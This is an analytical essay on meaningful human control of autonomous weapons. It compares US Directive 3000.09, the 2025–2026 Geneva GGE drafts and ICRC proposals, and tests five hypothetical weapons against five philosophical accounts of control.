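The timer should be separate from the targeting software, so that a single fault cannot disable both. When time runs out, the weapon should stop searching and disarm its warhead, because an armed drone on the ground is dangerous to whoever finds it. If the weapon cannot return, it should land or crash somewhere the planner has chosen.

The target profile should be as narrow as the mission allows. The software should let a planner make it stricter, but never looser than the settings engineers have tested. If sensor readings conflict, the weapon should not attack. A small warhead limits the harm from a single mistake. Horowitz and Scharre raise the danger of a repeated mistake, and a cap on the number of attacks limits the harm from that.

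Wood rules out weapons that learn in the field, because people would no longer have ultimate control over the program. McFarland, replying to a reader, is less strict. He suggests that developers could allow learning if they can guarantee that any new behaviour would be lawful, but admits it is unsettled whether each significant change would need another legal review. Until someone can give that guarantee, a ban on learning in the field is safer, as it was for Sparrow's responsibility condition. The weapon could check at launch that its software is identical to the version that passed its tests.

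Tests have to reproduce the conditions of the mission. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre's paper, told the UN talks that testing should take place "in a realistic operating environment". For the anti-tank weapon, this means testing against local farmers' tractors, on local soil and in the expected weather. The testers should also try to deceive it. Devitt describes a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence.

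The weapon should be unable to launch until someone has entered an area, a time limit and a target profile, and has confirmed that the intelligence they are based on is recent. The launch system could also calculate when that intelligence will become too old and block any mission that would run past that time.

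## What governments and military rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires limits on where and for how long they can attack. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and released a new version in January 2023, which Sari (2026) still cites for the American definition. Diplomats in Geneva have spent years drafting a text on the same subject. An engineer could read both documents as lists of design requirements, and most of their clauses resemble at least one of the five accounts.

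### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase, and neither version explains what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. Taken alone, the phrase fits almost any account. Sharkey could say that the appropriate level is a person deliberating about each target, while Himmelreich could say that a commander who decides whether to launch is also exercising judgement.

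The rest of the directive is more specific and mostly resembles the account based on limits set before launch. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. Otherwise it must stop, or get more input from the operator before it continues. The resemblance is partly due to a shared author. Paul Scharre, who defended that account with Horowitz, led the group that drafted the 2012 version, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

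The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, for example one that shows which actions they have to perform and which the weapon will perform. The interface must give feedback on the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are close to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' call for shared representations. The stated purpose of the rules is to help operators make informed decisions about targets, but a display could have all these features and still give the operator very little information about the target. For example, it might show that a drone is armed, searching and low on fuel, but not whether the vehicle below is a tank or a tractor.

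It is unclear how long operators must be able to switch the weapon off. The interface rules also apply to homing missiles that nobody can recall, so they can hardly require every weapon to accept an abort signal in flight. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 version applies to weapons, seem to go further. They require the ability to disengage or deactivate "deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If "deployed" means "in flight", an AI weapon without a data link would have to detect its own errors, but a drone that misidentifies a tractor as a tank has no indication of the error. If it means "in service", an army could comply by grounding its other drones after one mistakenly kills a civilian.

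Another clause requires technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The armed services must also certify that operators have received training in what the weapon can do. Both rules resemble tracing, but tracing needs at least one person who understands enough, and "relevant personnel" can be several people who each understand only part. The engineers might understand the software, the operators the controls and a senior official the legal risk, without any of them understanding enough to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition.

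On reliability, the directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and says it does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Simpson and Müller, who compare weapons with bridges, would find this sensible if the tolerance was fair. The directive sets no figure for those levels, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the work on minimum thresholds.

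Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps to the limits on time and area, and takes account of the risk to anything that is not a target. Some weapons are exempt from this review:

- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers
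- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

The exemptions cover only weapons used against equipment, so a gun like Phalanx would qualify when it fires at missiles, but a drone that targets infantry would not. This rule is weaker than Sparrow's respect condition, because the officials could still approve the drone. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

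### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026. It worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, and lists measures that states should take.

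| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Closest account | What an engineer would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | A human decision for every attack, or control by order | Does the human assess each attack or the whole mission? |
| Effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, for instance through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits set before launch | How large can the limits be? |
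| No significant change to the mission parameters by the weapon without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | Sparrow's responsibility condition, or limits set before launch | Which changes are significant? |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A human decision for every attack if a person can abort, limits set before launch if a timer is enough | Does anyone need to be able to recall the weapon? |
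| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Limits set before launch | Can the objects have people inside? |

The draft's clause limiting the number of engagements is compatible with rival accounts because it does not set the number. A limit of one engagement per order would come close to Article 36's standard. A limit of fifty would also satisfy the clause, but it would allow a weapon that Wood could defend and Article 36 would probably reject.

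According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair raised this ambiguity in 2025 by asking delegates whether the phrase "context-appropriate" acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Article 36 and Wood disagree on much the same question, and the December draft does not settle it.

Under the draft, states must ensure that individuals are accountable, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Sparrow would agree with the last point, but a rule that people remain responsible does not make it fair to blame any particular officer, and Sparrow objects to closing the responsibility gap by stipulation. The draft includes some practical help in its provisions on understandable interfaces, training, realistic simulations and measures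 against automation bias.

### What the final text lost

The draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 went further. Its paragraph 39(c) required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). None of these words appears in the December draft. Predictability and reliability matter most to Himmelreich and Wood, who require commanders to be able to foresee what a weapon might do. Traceability and explainability would help investigators trace a strike to the people behind it, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want.

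After a revised draft appeared on 3 September, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three requirements, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus at a meeting officially dated 4 September, which ran into the early hours of the 5th. By then all four requirements had gone, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports. The organisation blames demands by Russia, the United States and some other governments for weakening provisions that had wide support. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

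Instead of the four requirements, the chair's summary states that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a weaker demand, because an officer can understand that a weapon is unreliable.

Human Rights Watch also notes that the final text no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the design and development of weapons, and that it covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) instead of international law as a whole. The loss of "design and development" may matter most to engineers. The December draft said that its prohibitions and measures must inform a weapon's design as well as its use. A rule about use applies to a commander who already has the weapon and cannot add an abort link that the designer left out.

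The 3 September draft also dropped an earlier paragraph against manufacturing or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Cuba, New Zealand and Chile were among the states that objected or expressed regret.

Even the central phrase changed, and by the last day delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the original wording and stressed that these weapons must stay under human judgement and control. The word order could matter because "human" naturally describes both nouns in "human judgement and control", whereas a government could argue that "control and human judgment" lets software do the controlling. Human Rights Watch reads the final text as requiring human control too, which is the more natural reading given the history of the talks.

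The text is clearer about which weapons it covers. Before the group adopted the definition, the chair stated for the record how delegates understood it, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon falls under the definition if it is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between weapons used against a group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, and weapons that choose targets themselves within a category. Only the second kind counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

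The American directive makes almost the same distinction. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the weapon is meant to attack only a particular formation of tanks that an operator has selected, but a model of tank is too general to count as a selected group. The same missile would therefore be classed differently depending on whether the order was "attack those tanks" or "attack any tank of this type". Himmelreich makes a similar distinction between bombing a compound and patrolling a region.

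### What the Red Cross wants to add

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for a treaty but thought it left out two important rules. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The July draft addressed unpredictable weapons by banning the use of any whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it did not ban weapons that target people.

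The ICRC proposed a ban on weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. The ban would give designers an unusually clear rule, because an inspector can check whether a target profile describes a human body. Crewed tanks would presumably remain permissible targets, because the profile describes the vehicle.

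Sparrow's respect condition would lead to much the same limit, but the ICRC argues for it on other grounds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of the weapons. These reasons depend less on public attitudes than Sparrow's argument from convention does, but the first would weaken if sensors became very good at recognising surrender.

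The ICRC's second proposal restricts the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, so unlike a tank, they can go back to being civilian. An army might use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to its usual route by the afternoon. A weapon still following the morning's plan could then attack a bus full of passengers.

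This rule deals well with facts that change after launch, but it does nothing about sensor errors. A weapon that may attack only tanks will still attack a tractor if it misidentifies the tractor as a tank. The reliability requirement was meant to prevent that, but the September text no longer contains it. The ICRC's second proposal would protect farmers much better with that requirement.

### The November conference

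The experts' report went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. That is a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to give negotiators a year to produce a protocol. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among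 those opposed.

Delegates agreed after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The conference president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. (The Associated Press gives the word as "elaborate".) Anews reports that the experts will continue in 2027 and 2028 and are due to recommend a legal form for the instrument in 2028. A binding protocol is still possible. The ICRC regretted the result and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

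The extra time could be useful if the experts spend it on the questions in the table's right-hand column. But Austria argued in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the disagreements left over from the last one.

### Agreement without a test

Diplomats had good reason to choose wording that almost everyone could accept, because it let each government join the consensus in September and keep its own idea of control. Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. A week later, Russia said that states should decide the forms and methods of control, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same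 meeting, Austria said that humans must always remain in control. If the text had required an operator to approve each attack, or had plainly said that planning beforehand was enough, at least one of these governments would probably have rejected it.

An engineer has to pick one reading and design to it. Suppose a defence ministry wants a tank-hunting drone whose effects the commander can "adequately" anticipate and control, in the wording of the December draft. One company offers a drone that searches two square kilometres for 20 minutes and asks an operator before each strike. Another offers one that searches 200 square kilometres for 12 hours without contacting anyone. Both have limits on area, duration and type of target. An inspector relying only on the draft could not say that one passed and the other failed.

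How "adequately" is interpreted also determines how much testing the drone needs. Supporting a limit of 2% on unlawful strikes would take about 150 clean test missions, while a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 at the same level of confidence. A company that does not know which limit applies cannot plan its tests or estimate their cost.

Some of the clauses are easier to check because they concern whether a feature exists. An inspector can find out whether a weapon has a timer and whether its software can change its own target profile in flight. The wording doesn't settle questions of degree, such as how large an area or how much risk to allow, and the five accounts differ most on these.

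Vague wording is not unusual in high-level legal rules, and it does little harm if someone at a lower level turns it into figures. The American directive at least gives that job to a named official. Governments meeting in Geneva have not agreed that anyone should set figures for all of them. Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data. Two countries could therefore test the same drone against different figures, reach opposite verdicts, and have no way of checking each other's results.

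## Five weapons judged by each account

Two countries can agree on every test result for a weapon and still disagree about whether humans control it, because they may mean different things by control. Applying all five accounts to the same weapons makes these disagreements easier to see. A detail such as one more warhead or a few more hours in the air can change a verdict.

### The weapons

The ship's gun, which works like Phalanx, shoots down incoming missiles over open sea. An officer switches the gun to automatic when an attack seems likely, watches it, and can switch it off. If a missile travels at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it six kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds before impact, which is too little time to consider each missile in a salvo.

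The tank munition searches a fenced area of moorland, two kilometres square, for one hour. It has one warhead and no data link. Wood mentions two similar real weapons, the Brimstone missile, which finds tanks by radar, and the BAT, an American munition that finds them by sound. According to Sparrow's 2007 paper, the US Air Force designed another, LOCAAS, to search 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres, more than twenty times the fenced area) with a laser radar and to choose between three warhead settings. The tank munition cannot tell a tank from a tractor, but the officer who launches it knows this and has recent pictures of the moor that show no tractors. The officer expects enemy tanks to cross the moor but has not seen any.

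The patrol drone carries four missiles and flies for a day over 5,000 square kilometres of countryside and small towns. Its mission is to attack enemy fighters. It loses contact with its commander soon after launch and continues its mission. Its software does not change in flight, and its target profile is a person carrying a rifle. Sparrow points out that such a weapon would have to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even a perfect rifle detector would not reliably identify fighters, because in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour.

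In the recommended strike, software searches phone records for suspected fighters and recommends killing one man. An operator sees the man's photograph, a score and live video of his house, and has ten seconds to approve. The missile launches only if the operator approves, so strictly speaking this is not an autonomous weapon. The programmers know that the software often confuses people who have used the same phone, but they assume that the army will take responsibility for how it uses the results. The commander and the operator accept that responsibility, but they believe the programmers have fixed the fault.

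The surrender-aware drone is imaginary. It hunts enemy soldiers in a small valley for one hour, carries four missiles, and has no link through which anyone could recall it. The officer who launches it understands its test results and accepts responsibility for what it does. Unlike the patrol drone, it reliably recognises surrender, spares the wounded and calls off any attack that would harm civilians disproportionately. In 2016 Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer with these abilities unless it had human-level intelligence, since a gravely wounded soldier, for example, can look much like one lying in ambush. Assuming these abilities sets aside the worry about mistakes and leaves the objections that better software could not resolve.

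### How the weapons fare

Sparrow's conditions of responsibility and respect have separate columns in the table. An asterisk marks a verdict that an author of the account has given on weapons of that kind, and the other verdicts come from applying the account to the weapon. The column on human decisions uses Article 36's standard, because all five weapons fail on Sharkey's stricter scale.

| Weapon | Human decision for every attack | Responsibility | Respect | Tracking of reasons and tracing | Control by order | Limits before launch |
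|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Depends: is a salvo one attack or several? | Pass: the gun follows fixed rules | Pass: its targets are missiles | Pass: few moral reasons matter in open sea | Pass: it fires only after an officer switches it on | Pass*: narrow task and targets |
| Tank munition | Pass: one order, one strike | Pass*: like other long-range weapons | Depends: tanks have crews | Depends: it cannot recognise surrender | Pass: it attacks only if an officer launches it | Pass*: small area, short time, known weakness |
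| Patrol drone | Fail*: it goes from attack to attack without orders | Depends: is it a tool, or does it choose? | Fail*: a machine hunts people | Fail*: unsupervised attacks in a complex setting | Pass*: the commander controls "some target or none" | Fail: too wide to foresee the victims |
| Recommended strike | Depends: does the operator understand the target? | Depends*: the operator relies on software | Pass: a person decides to kill this man | Fail: nobody both knows the fault and expects the blame | Pass: the missile needs the operator's approval | Depends*: does the operator simply defer? |
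| Surrender-aware drone | Fail*: it goes from attack to attack without orders | Fail: it makes the choices and cannot take the blame | Fail*: a machine hunts people | Pass: it responds to surrender and civilian harm | Pass: it attacks only if an officer launches it | Pass: small valley, one hour |

The ship's gun poses no problem for Sparrow because he classes Phalanx as automatic, not autonomous. It also passes on Himmelreich's account, but that result is less informative because his argument about responsibility does not cover a captain whose ship will sink if the gun stays off.

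The tank munition only just passes on human decisions. Article 36 was prepared to accept artillery shells that pick their own target within a small area, but this munition operates for up to an hour, much longer than a shell takes to descend. It helps that the munition can strike only once, so it cannot start another attack without a new order. It also stops by itself when the hour ends, and Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene.

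On responsibility, the verdict depends on which real weapon the munition resembles. Sparrow listed the BAT among the autonomous weapons of 2007, which he thought were still like other long-range weapons. But a note in the same paper singles out LOCAAS as a weapon meant to make its own decisions about identifying and destroying targets. Both weapons find tanks without help, and the only clear differences between them are LOCAAS's choice of warhead settings and its wider range of targets. The munition on the moor is closer to the BAT.

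The patrol drone passes only on Himmelreich's account. Wood holds that responsible use demands narrow limits on area and time, so failing the drone on limits seems right, although Wood might prefer to say that the commander controls the drone but uses it negligently. Either way, convicting the commander could be hard. Roff and Moyes report an argument that a commander might at most be responsible for recklessness, and note that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for it during hostilities.

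### An approved strike that nobody understands

The recommended strike includes what Article 36 asked for in 2013, a human decision on an individual attack. Suppose the operator uses the ten seconds to match the man's face to the photograph and check on the video that nobody else is near. A human has then judged this attack on a generous reading of the standard, but has only pressed a button on a stricter one, because nothing on the screen shows why the software chose this man. Roff and Moyes deny that approval without understanding is control.

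Even on the generous reading, the strike fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because no one both knows about the fault and expects the blame. The programmers know about the fault, and the commander and the operator expect the blame. If the man is a baker who bought a fighter's old phone, he dies even though everyone did what they thought was their job.

The officer who gave operators only ten seconds may deserve blame for the haste, but there is still nobody who understood the system and expected to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to die, or all of them will. They cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. The officer also puts someone else in a bad position, so one might trace responsibility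 back to the officer too. But the officer believes the software works, while the captain knows what will happen to the prisoners.

More time would not solve this problem. Given an hour, the operator could watch the house and count the people in it, but would still have no reason to doubt the phone records. A warning that the software confuses people who have used the same phone would help more, because the operator already expects the blame and would then know which evidence to question. With that warning, the strike could satisfy tracing even under the ten-second limit, though the limit might still make it fail Article 36's standard.

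Wood objects that the software gives its answer first, which influences everything the operator then considers. Wood calls operators who simply defer to it "minotaur", a term for a partnership in which the machine does the thinking and the human acts on it. This objection would no longer apply if the operator examined every recommendation properly and rejected a third of them, but the tracing problem would remain as long as nobody mentioned the phones.

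On Himmelreich's account, the operator has a more specific kind of control than the commander of either drone. In all relevantly similar situations, the missile hits this man's house if the operator approves and is not launched otherwise. The operator therefore controls whether this particular man is killed, but not whether an enemy fighter is killed, since that depends on who used the phone. An operator who approved every recommendation without looking would have the same control.

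The operator is in much the same position as the fighter pilot in Sparrow's 2007 paper, who depends on a computer's display. Sparrow raises a similar worry about missile defence, where software might have to track hundreds of real and dummy warheads. He hopes a human will launch any counter-strike, but the software's role would still be critical.

Respect is easier to secure, because a person has decided that this particular man should die. But ten seconds with a photograph and a score hardly seem enough. Nagel would want the attacker to respond to the man himself, and this operator is responding mostly to the score.

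### A drone that judges for itself

Suppose the surrender-aware drone finds three soldiers in its first ten minutes and acts as a conscientious soldier might. It passes over one who is badly wounded and another who has raised his hands. The third is setting up a mortar beside an occupied farmhouse, so the drone waits to fire until he has moved away from the house.

This behaviour satisfies tracking of reasons, and the officer's knowledge and acceptance of responsibility satisfy tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, who thinks an operator must also make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They explicitly allow for highly autonomous weapons in future, provided that the technology and the institutions around it improve and armies use the weapons only for suitable operations.

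The drone passes partly because its mission is short. Whether harm to civilians is disproportionate depends on things that no sensor in the valley can detect. Sparrow lists the military advantage of the attack, the other ways of achieving it, and the consequences of waiting. Suppose the mortar was there to defend a bridge, and friendly troops capture the bridge 20 minutes after launch. Destroying the mortar is now worth less and may no longer justify the same risk to the family in the farmhouse, but the drone has no way of finding this out. Such changes may be rare within an hour, but they would be common over a week, so a drone on a week-long mission would fail however good its sensors were.

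For Roff and Moyes, the length of the mission is one problem, and another is that nobody ordered the attack on the man with the mortar or made a legal judgement about it. A defender of the drone could answer that its assessment was better than most officers' would have been. Roff and Moyes could reply that a machine that reaches the right answer has still not applied the law. Their position is consistent, but if human approval led to more civilian deaths than the drone's own assessments, they would have to accept those deaths in order to have a person decide.

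Adding a link that let an officer stop the drone would not satisfy them, since the officer would still not have ordered each attack. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025) argues for prohibiting weapons with a human out of the loop but holds that some with a human on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions, so the link could make a difference there. Without it, Miller's rule treats the surrender-aware drone, the patrol drone and the tank munition alike. That seems too coarse, because the munition can strike once on an empty moor, while the patrol drone can strike four times among people who carry rifles for many reasons.

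The drone's good judgement counts against it under Sparrow's responsibility condition, because weighing a mortar against a farmhouse looks like the drone's own choice. If the drone instead fired at everyone in the valley, the commander would plainly be responsible for the massacre. This is awkward for Sparrow's account, since sparing the right people should not make a weapon less acceptable. Sparrow could reply that the cruder drone would still be wrong because it is indiscriminate. Robillard would deny that the choice is the drone's and attribute it to the people who designed and launched it, in which case the drone might meet the condition.

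Improving a weapon's judgement does not answer the objections based on respect either, because neither the Nagelian argument nor Sparrow's argument from convention depends on how accurately the weapon picks its targets.

### Five differences behind the verdicts

The recommended strike does relatively well under the accounts where the surrender-aware drone does badly, and vice versa. The accounts differ on who must have control, over what, when, through what kind of connection, and for what purpose.

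| Account | Who | Over what | When | Connection | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision for every attack | The commander or operator | Each attack | While the information is still relevant | A person orders or approves it | Human legal judgement |
| Responsibility | Someone who can fairly take the blame | The choice of target | Before the attack | The weapon carries out a person's choice | Fair blame |
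| Respect | The person who kills | The treatment of the enemy | When choosing whom to attack and how | The attack expresses a human attitude | Regard for the enemy as a person |
| Tracking of reasons and tracing | Anyone in the chain of design and use | The system's behaviour | At any stage | Behaviour responds to human moral reasons, and someone understands it | Preventing harm and fair blame |
| Control by order | The commander | Whether the weapon goes out and attacks some target or none | When giving the order | The outcome depends on the order | Responsibility for the risk |
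| Limits before launch | Planners and whoever launches the weapon | The range of possible attacks | Before launch | Limits rule out unwanted attacks | Lawful use and clear responsibility |

An account that counts more people as possible controllers is not always easier to satisfy. For the recommended strike, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept a programmer, a commander or an operator, but none of them qualifies. Article 36 requires only an operator who properly judges the attack, and on the generous reading there is one. Counting more people does help with the surrender-aware drone, because the relevant reasons can be those of the legislators and officials behind the law of war, even though they will never hear about the valley.

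The two also control different outcomes. The operator controls whether one particular man dies, while the drone's commander controls only whether the drone goes out and attacks any soldiers. Anyone who thinks control must extend to individual deaths will say that the operator has more control. But only the drone's commander can be confident that whoever dies will be a soldier who is still fighting. People who care more about which kinds of people the weapon kills will prefer the drone.

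Deciding closer to the attack helps when the facts may change, for example if the man's children come home from school. This appears to favour the operator, who decides seconds before the attack, over the drone's commander, who decides up to an hour before. But a later decision would not have saved the man, because the mistake was there from the beginning. The phone records pointed to the wrong man a week earlier and would still do so a week later.

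One can see how each weapon's attack depends on people by changing a single fact and asking whether the attack still happens. If the man is a baker and not a fighter, the recommended strike still goes ahead, because his innocence changes nothing on the screen. If the operator refuses to approve the strike, it does not happen, so it depends on approval but not on the man's innocence, the most important reason against it. A soldier can stop the surrender-aware drone's attack by raising his hands, but no officer can stop it after launch. Both weapons pass on Himmelreich's account because their attacks depend on an initial order or approval.

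The purposes conflict most sharply when one weapon makes fewer mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommended strikes kill the wrong person, compared with 1 of every 100 attacks by the surrender-aware drone. Someone who mainly wants to prevent wrongful deaths has a strong reason to choose the drone, but someone who wants a human to make every legal judgement will choose the recommended strikes, provided operators really do judge them, and will try to make them more accurate.

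If the purpose is fair blame, it matters what the blame is for. Roff and Moyes mention Roff's comparison of advanced weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A commander might be accountable for failing to train or look after the animal properly. Similarly, the drone's commander could be blamed for poor preparation, but not for choosing the man with the mortar. This would not help with the recommended strike, where the operator chose to kill the baker but had no way of knowing who he was.

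Differences in purpose probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. If the aim is for a human to apply the law to the facts of each attack, the decision has to come close to the attack and concern that attack in particular. Himmelreich starts by asking whether the commander lacks the control needed for responsibility, so he naturally looks at the order. Wood wants armies to be able to use weapons lawfully out of contact, so the important decisions have to come before launch. Two people who agree on every fact about a weapon may therefore have to settle what control is for before they can agree on whether the weapon is under control.

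### One warhead or four

Some changes to a weapon matter under only one account. Suppose engineers give the tank munition four warheads instead of one but leave its area, time limit, sensors and software unchanged. Enemy tanks from different units cross the moor 10, 30 and 50 minutes after launch, and the munition destroys each one.

The munition now fails Article 36's standard. With one warhead it could make only one attack, but with four it makes three attacks on a single order. The officer knew what was on the moor at launch, but nobody checked again before the second and third strikes.

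The other verdicts stay the same. Himmelreich's commander still controls whether the munition is launched and destroys some vehicles or none. The munition still follows a fixed target profile, so Sparrow has no more reason than before to say that it makes its own choices. The verdict on respect still depends on how one regards attacks on crewed tanks. The munition responds to moral reasons no better or worse than before, because the version with one warhead could not recognise a surrendering crew either. The officer still understands this and accepts responsibility.

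Wood would want the planner to account for the extra risk. If each strike has an independent 2% chance of hitting a tractor, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 2% for one strike to about 8% for four. A planner who had accepted a risk of up to 10% could still launch the munition. One who had accepted only 5% would have to load fewer warheads or find a way to make tractors even less likely to be there.

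The munition can also pass Article 36's test again without being altered. If the three tanks cross the moor in one column, an inspector could reasonably count the three strikes as a single attack.

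## Whether one design can satisfy every account

An engineer could bring the four-warhead munition back within Article 36's standard by adding a radio and requiring an officer's approval before each strike. The officer could also use the radio to call off the attack after a ceasefire, so the munition would respond better to moral reasons. But the enemy could jam the radio or use its signal to find the munition, and some tanks would escape before approval arrived.

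Many of the features that the five accounts require are compatible. A log of orders, for instance, does not make a design worse under any of them. Other requirements conflict, so improving a weapon under one account can make it worse under another.

### Flexible judgement and predictability

Tracking of reasons favours software that can notice a raised hand or a family in a farmhouse. Such software has to cope with situations no engineer listed beforehand, so its behaviour is hard to predict. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) contrasts programs that follow instructions written by people with systems that adapt to their surroundings. The adaptive systems handle an uncertain world better, but people find them harder to predict and control. The flexibility that helps with tracking of reasons therefore reduces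 the predictability that Wood's planner and Sparrow's responsible officer both need.

Engineers can ease this conflict by letting the flexible software only block attacks. A fixed target profile determines what the weapon may attack, and the flexible software checks for reasons not to attack. However unpredictable that software is, it cannot add a target. Suppose the profile alone would lead to attacks on 10 tanks and 2 tractors, and the software rejects one tank and one tractor. The weapon then attacks 9 tanks and 1 tractor, and the proportion of wrongful attacks falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10.

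This works only if the profile is already narrow. If it covers everyone with a rifle and the second program spares most of them, the second program is in effect choosing who dies, and Sparrow's objection applies again. A good test is whether the army could justify launching the weapon with the second program switched off.

The enemy may also learn to trigger refusals. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention tests in which image-recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. An enemy who could cause errors like these might be able to disguise a tank as a school bus.

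### A radio link and the enemy's jammer

A link helps most under Article 36's account and tracking of reasons. Himmelreich and Wood can do without one.

A weapon that only receives signals does not give away its position by transmitting, and it can still be recalled. Because it cannot send back pictures of a target, an officer could stop the mission after a ceasefire but could not judge each attack as it came up.

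The designer also has to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal. If it continues until it is recalled, jamming can prevent the commander from stopping the attack. Requiring repeatedly renewed permission protects civilians better, but lets the enemy easily end the mission by jamming.

Repeating the messages helps against random interference, but not against complete jamming. Suppose a weapon on a two-hour mission needs its permission renewed every 20 minutes, or five times in all, and random interference blocks half of all messages. If its base sends three messages for each renewal, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance that all five renewals succeed is about 51%. With ten messages for each renewal, that chance rises to over 99%. But a jammer that blocks everything for 20 minutes still ends the mission. Engineering therefore helps least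 where connections are worst, which is also where armies have most reason to want autonomy. Van Diggelen and colleagues list unreliable connections among the main reasons for wanting it, along with speed and the number of machines to control.

### Time to think and the speed of an attack

Deciding before an attack gives people time to think, but their information may go out of date. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping a way to adjust the plan at the last minute.

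This advice suits a slow mission better than it suits the ship's gun, whose crew has 20 seconds. That leaves little time for the deliberation Sharkey demands, but Wood's limits work as well as before. The problem also arises beyond missiles. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes people who must supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

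Detecting the attack earlier gives people more time. If an aircraft's radar picks up the missile 60 kilometres away instead of six, the crew has 200 seconds rather than 20. That may be enough to consider one missile, but with ten in a salvo the crew again has 20 seconds for each.

The gun could also require an officer's approval only when there is time to give it. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes two minutes to cover six kilometres, so the gun could wait for approval before firing at anything that slow and fire by itself only at faster objects. This rule would let an officer stop the gun from firing at a passing helicopter, but not at a friendly jet.

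Supervisors also have to stay alert. Suryana (2026), who studies automated cars, argues that operators keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. If the same is true of a gun crew, weeks of quiet sailing will weaken their supervision no matter how good the display is.

### Learning in the field and tested behaviour

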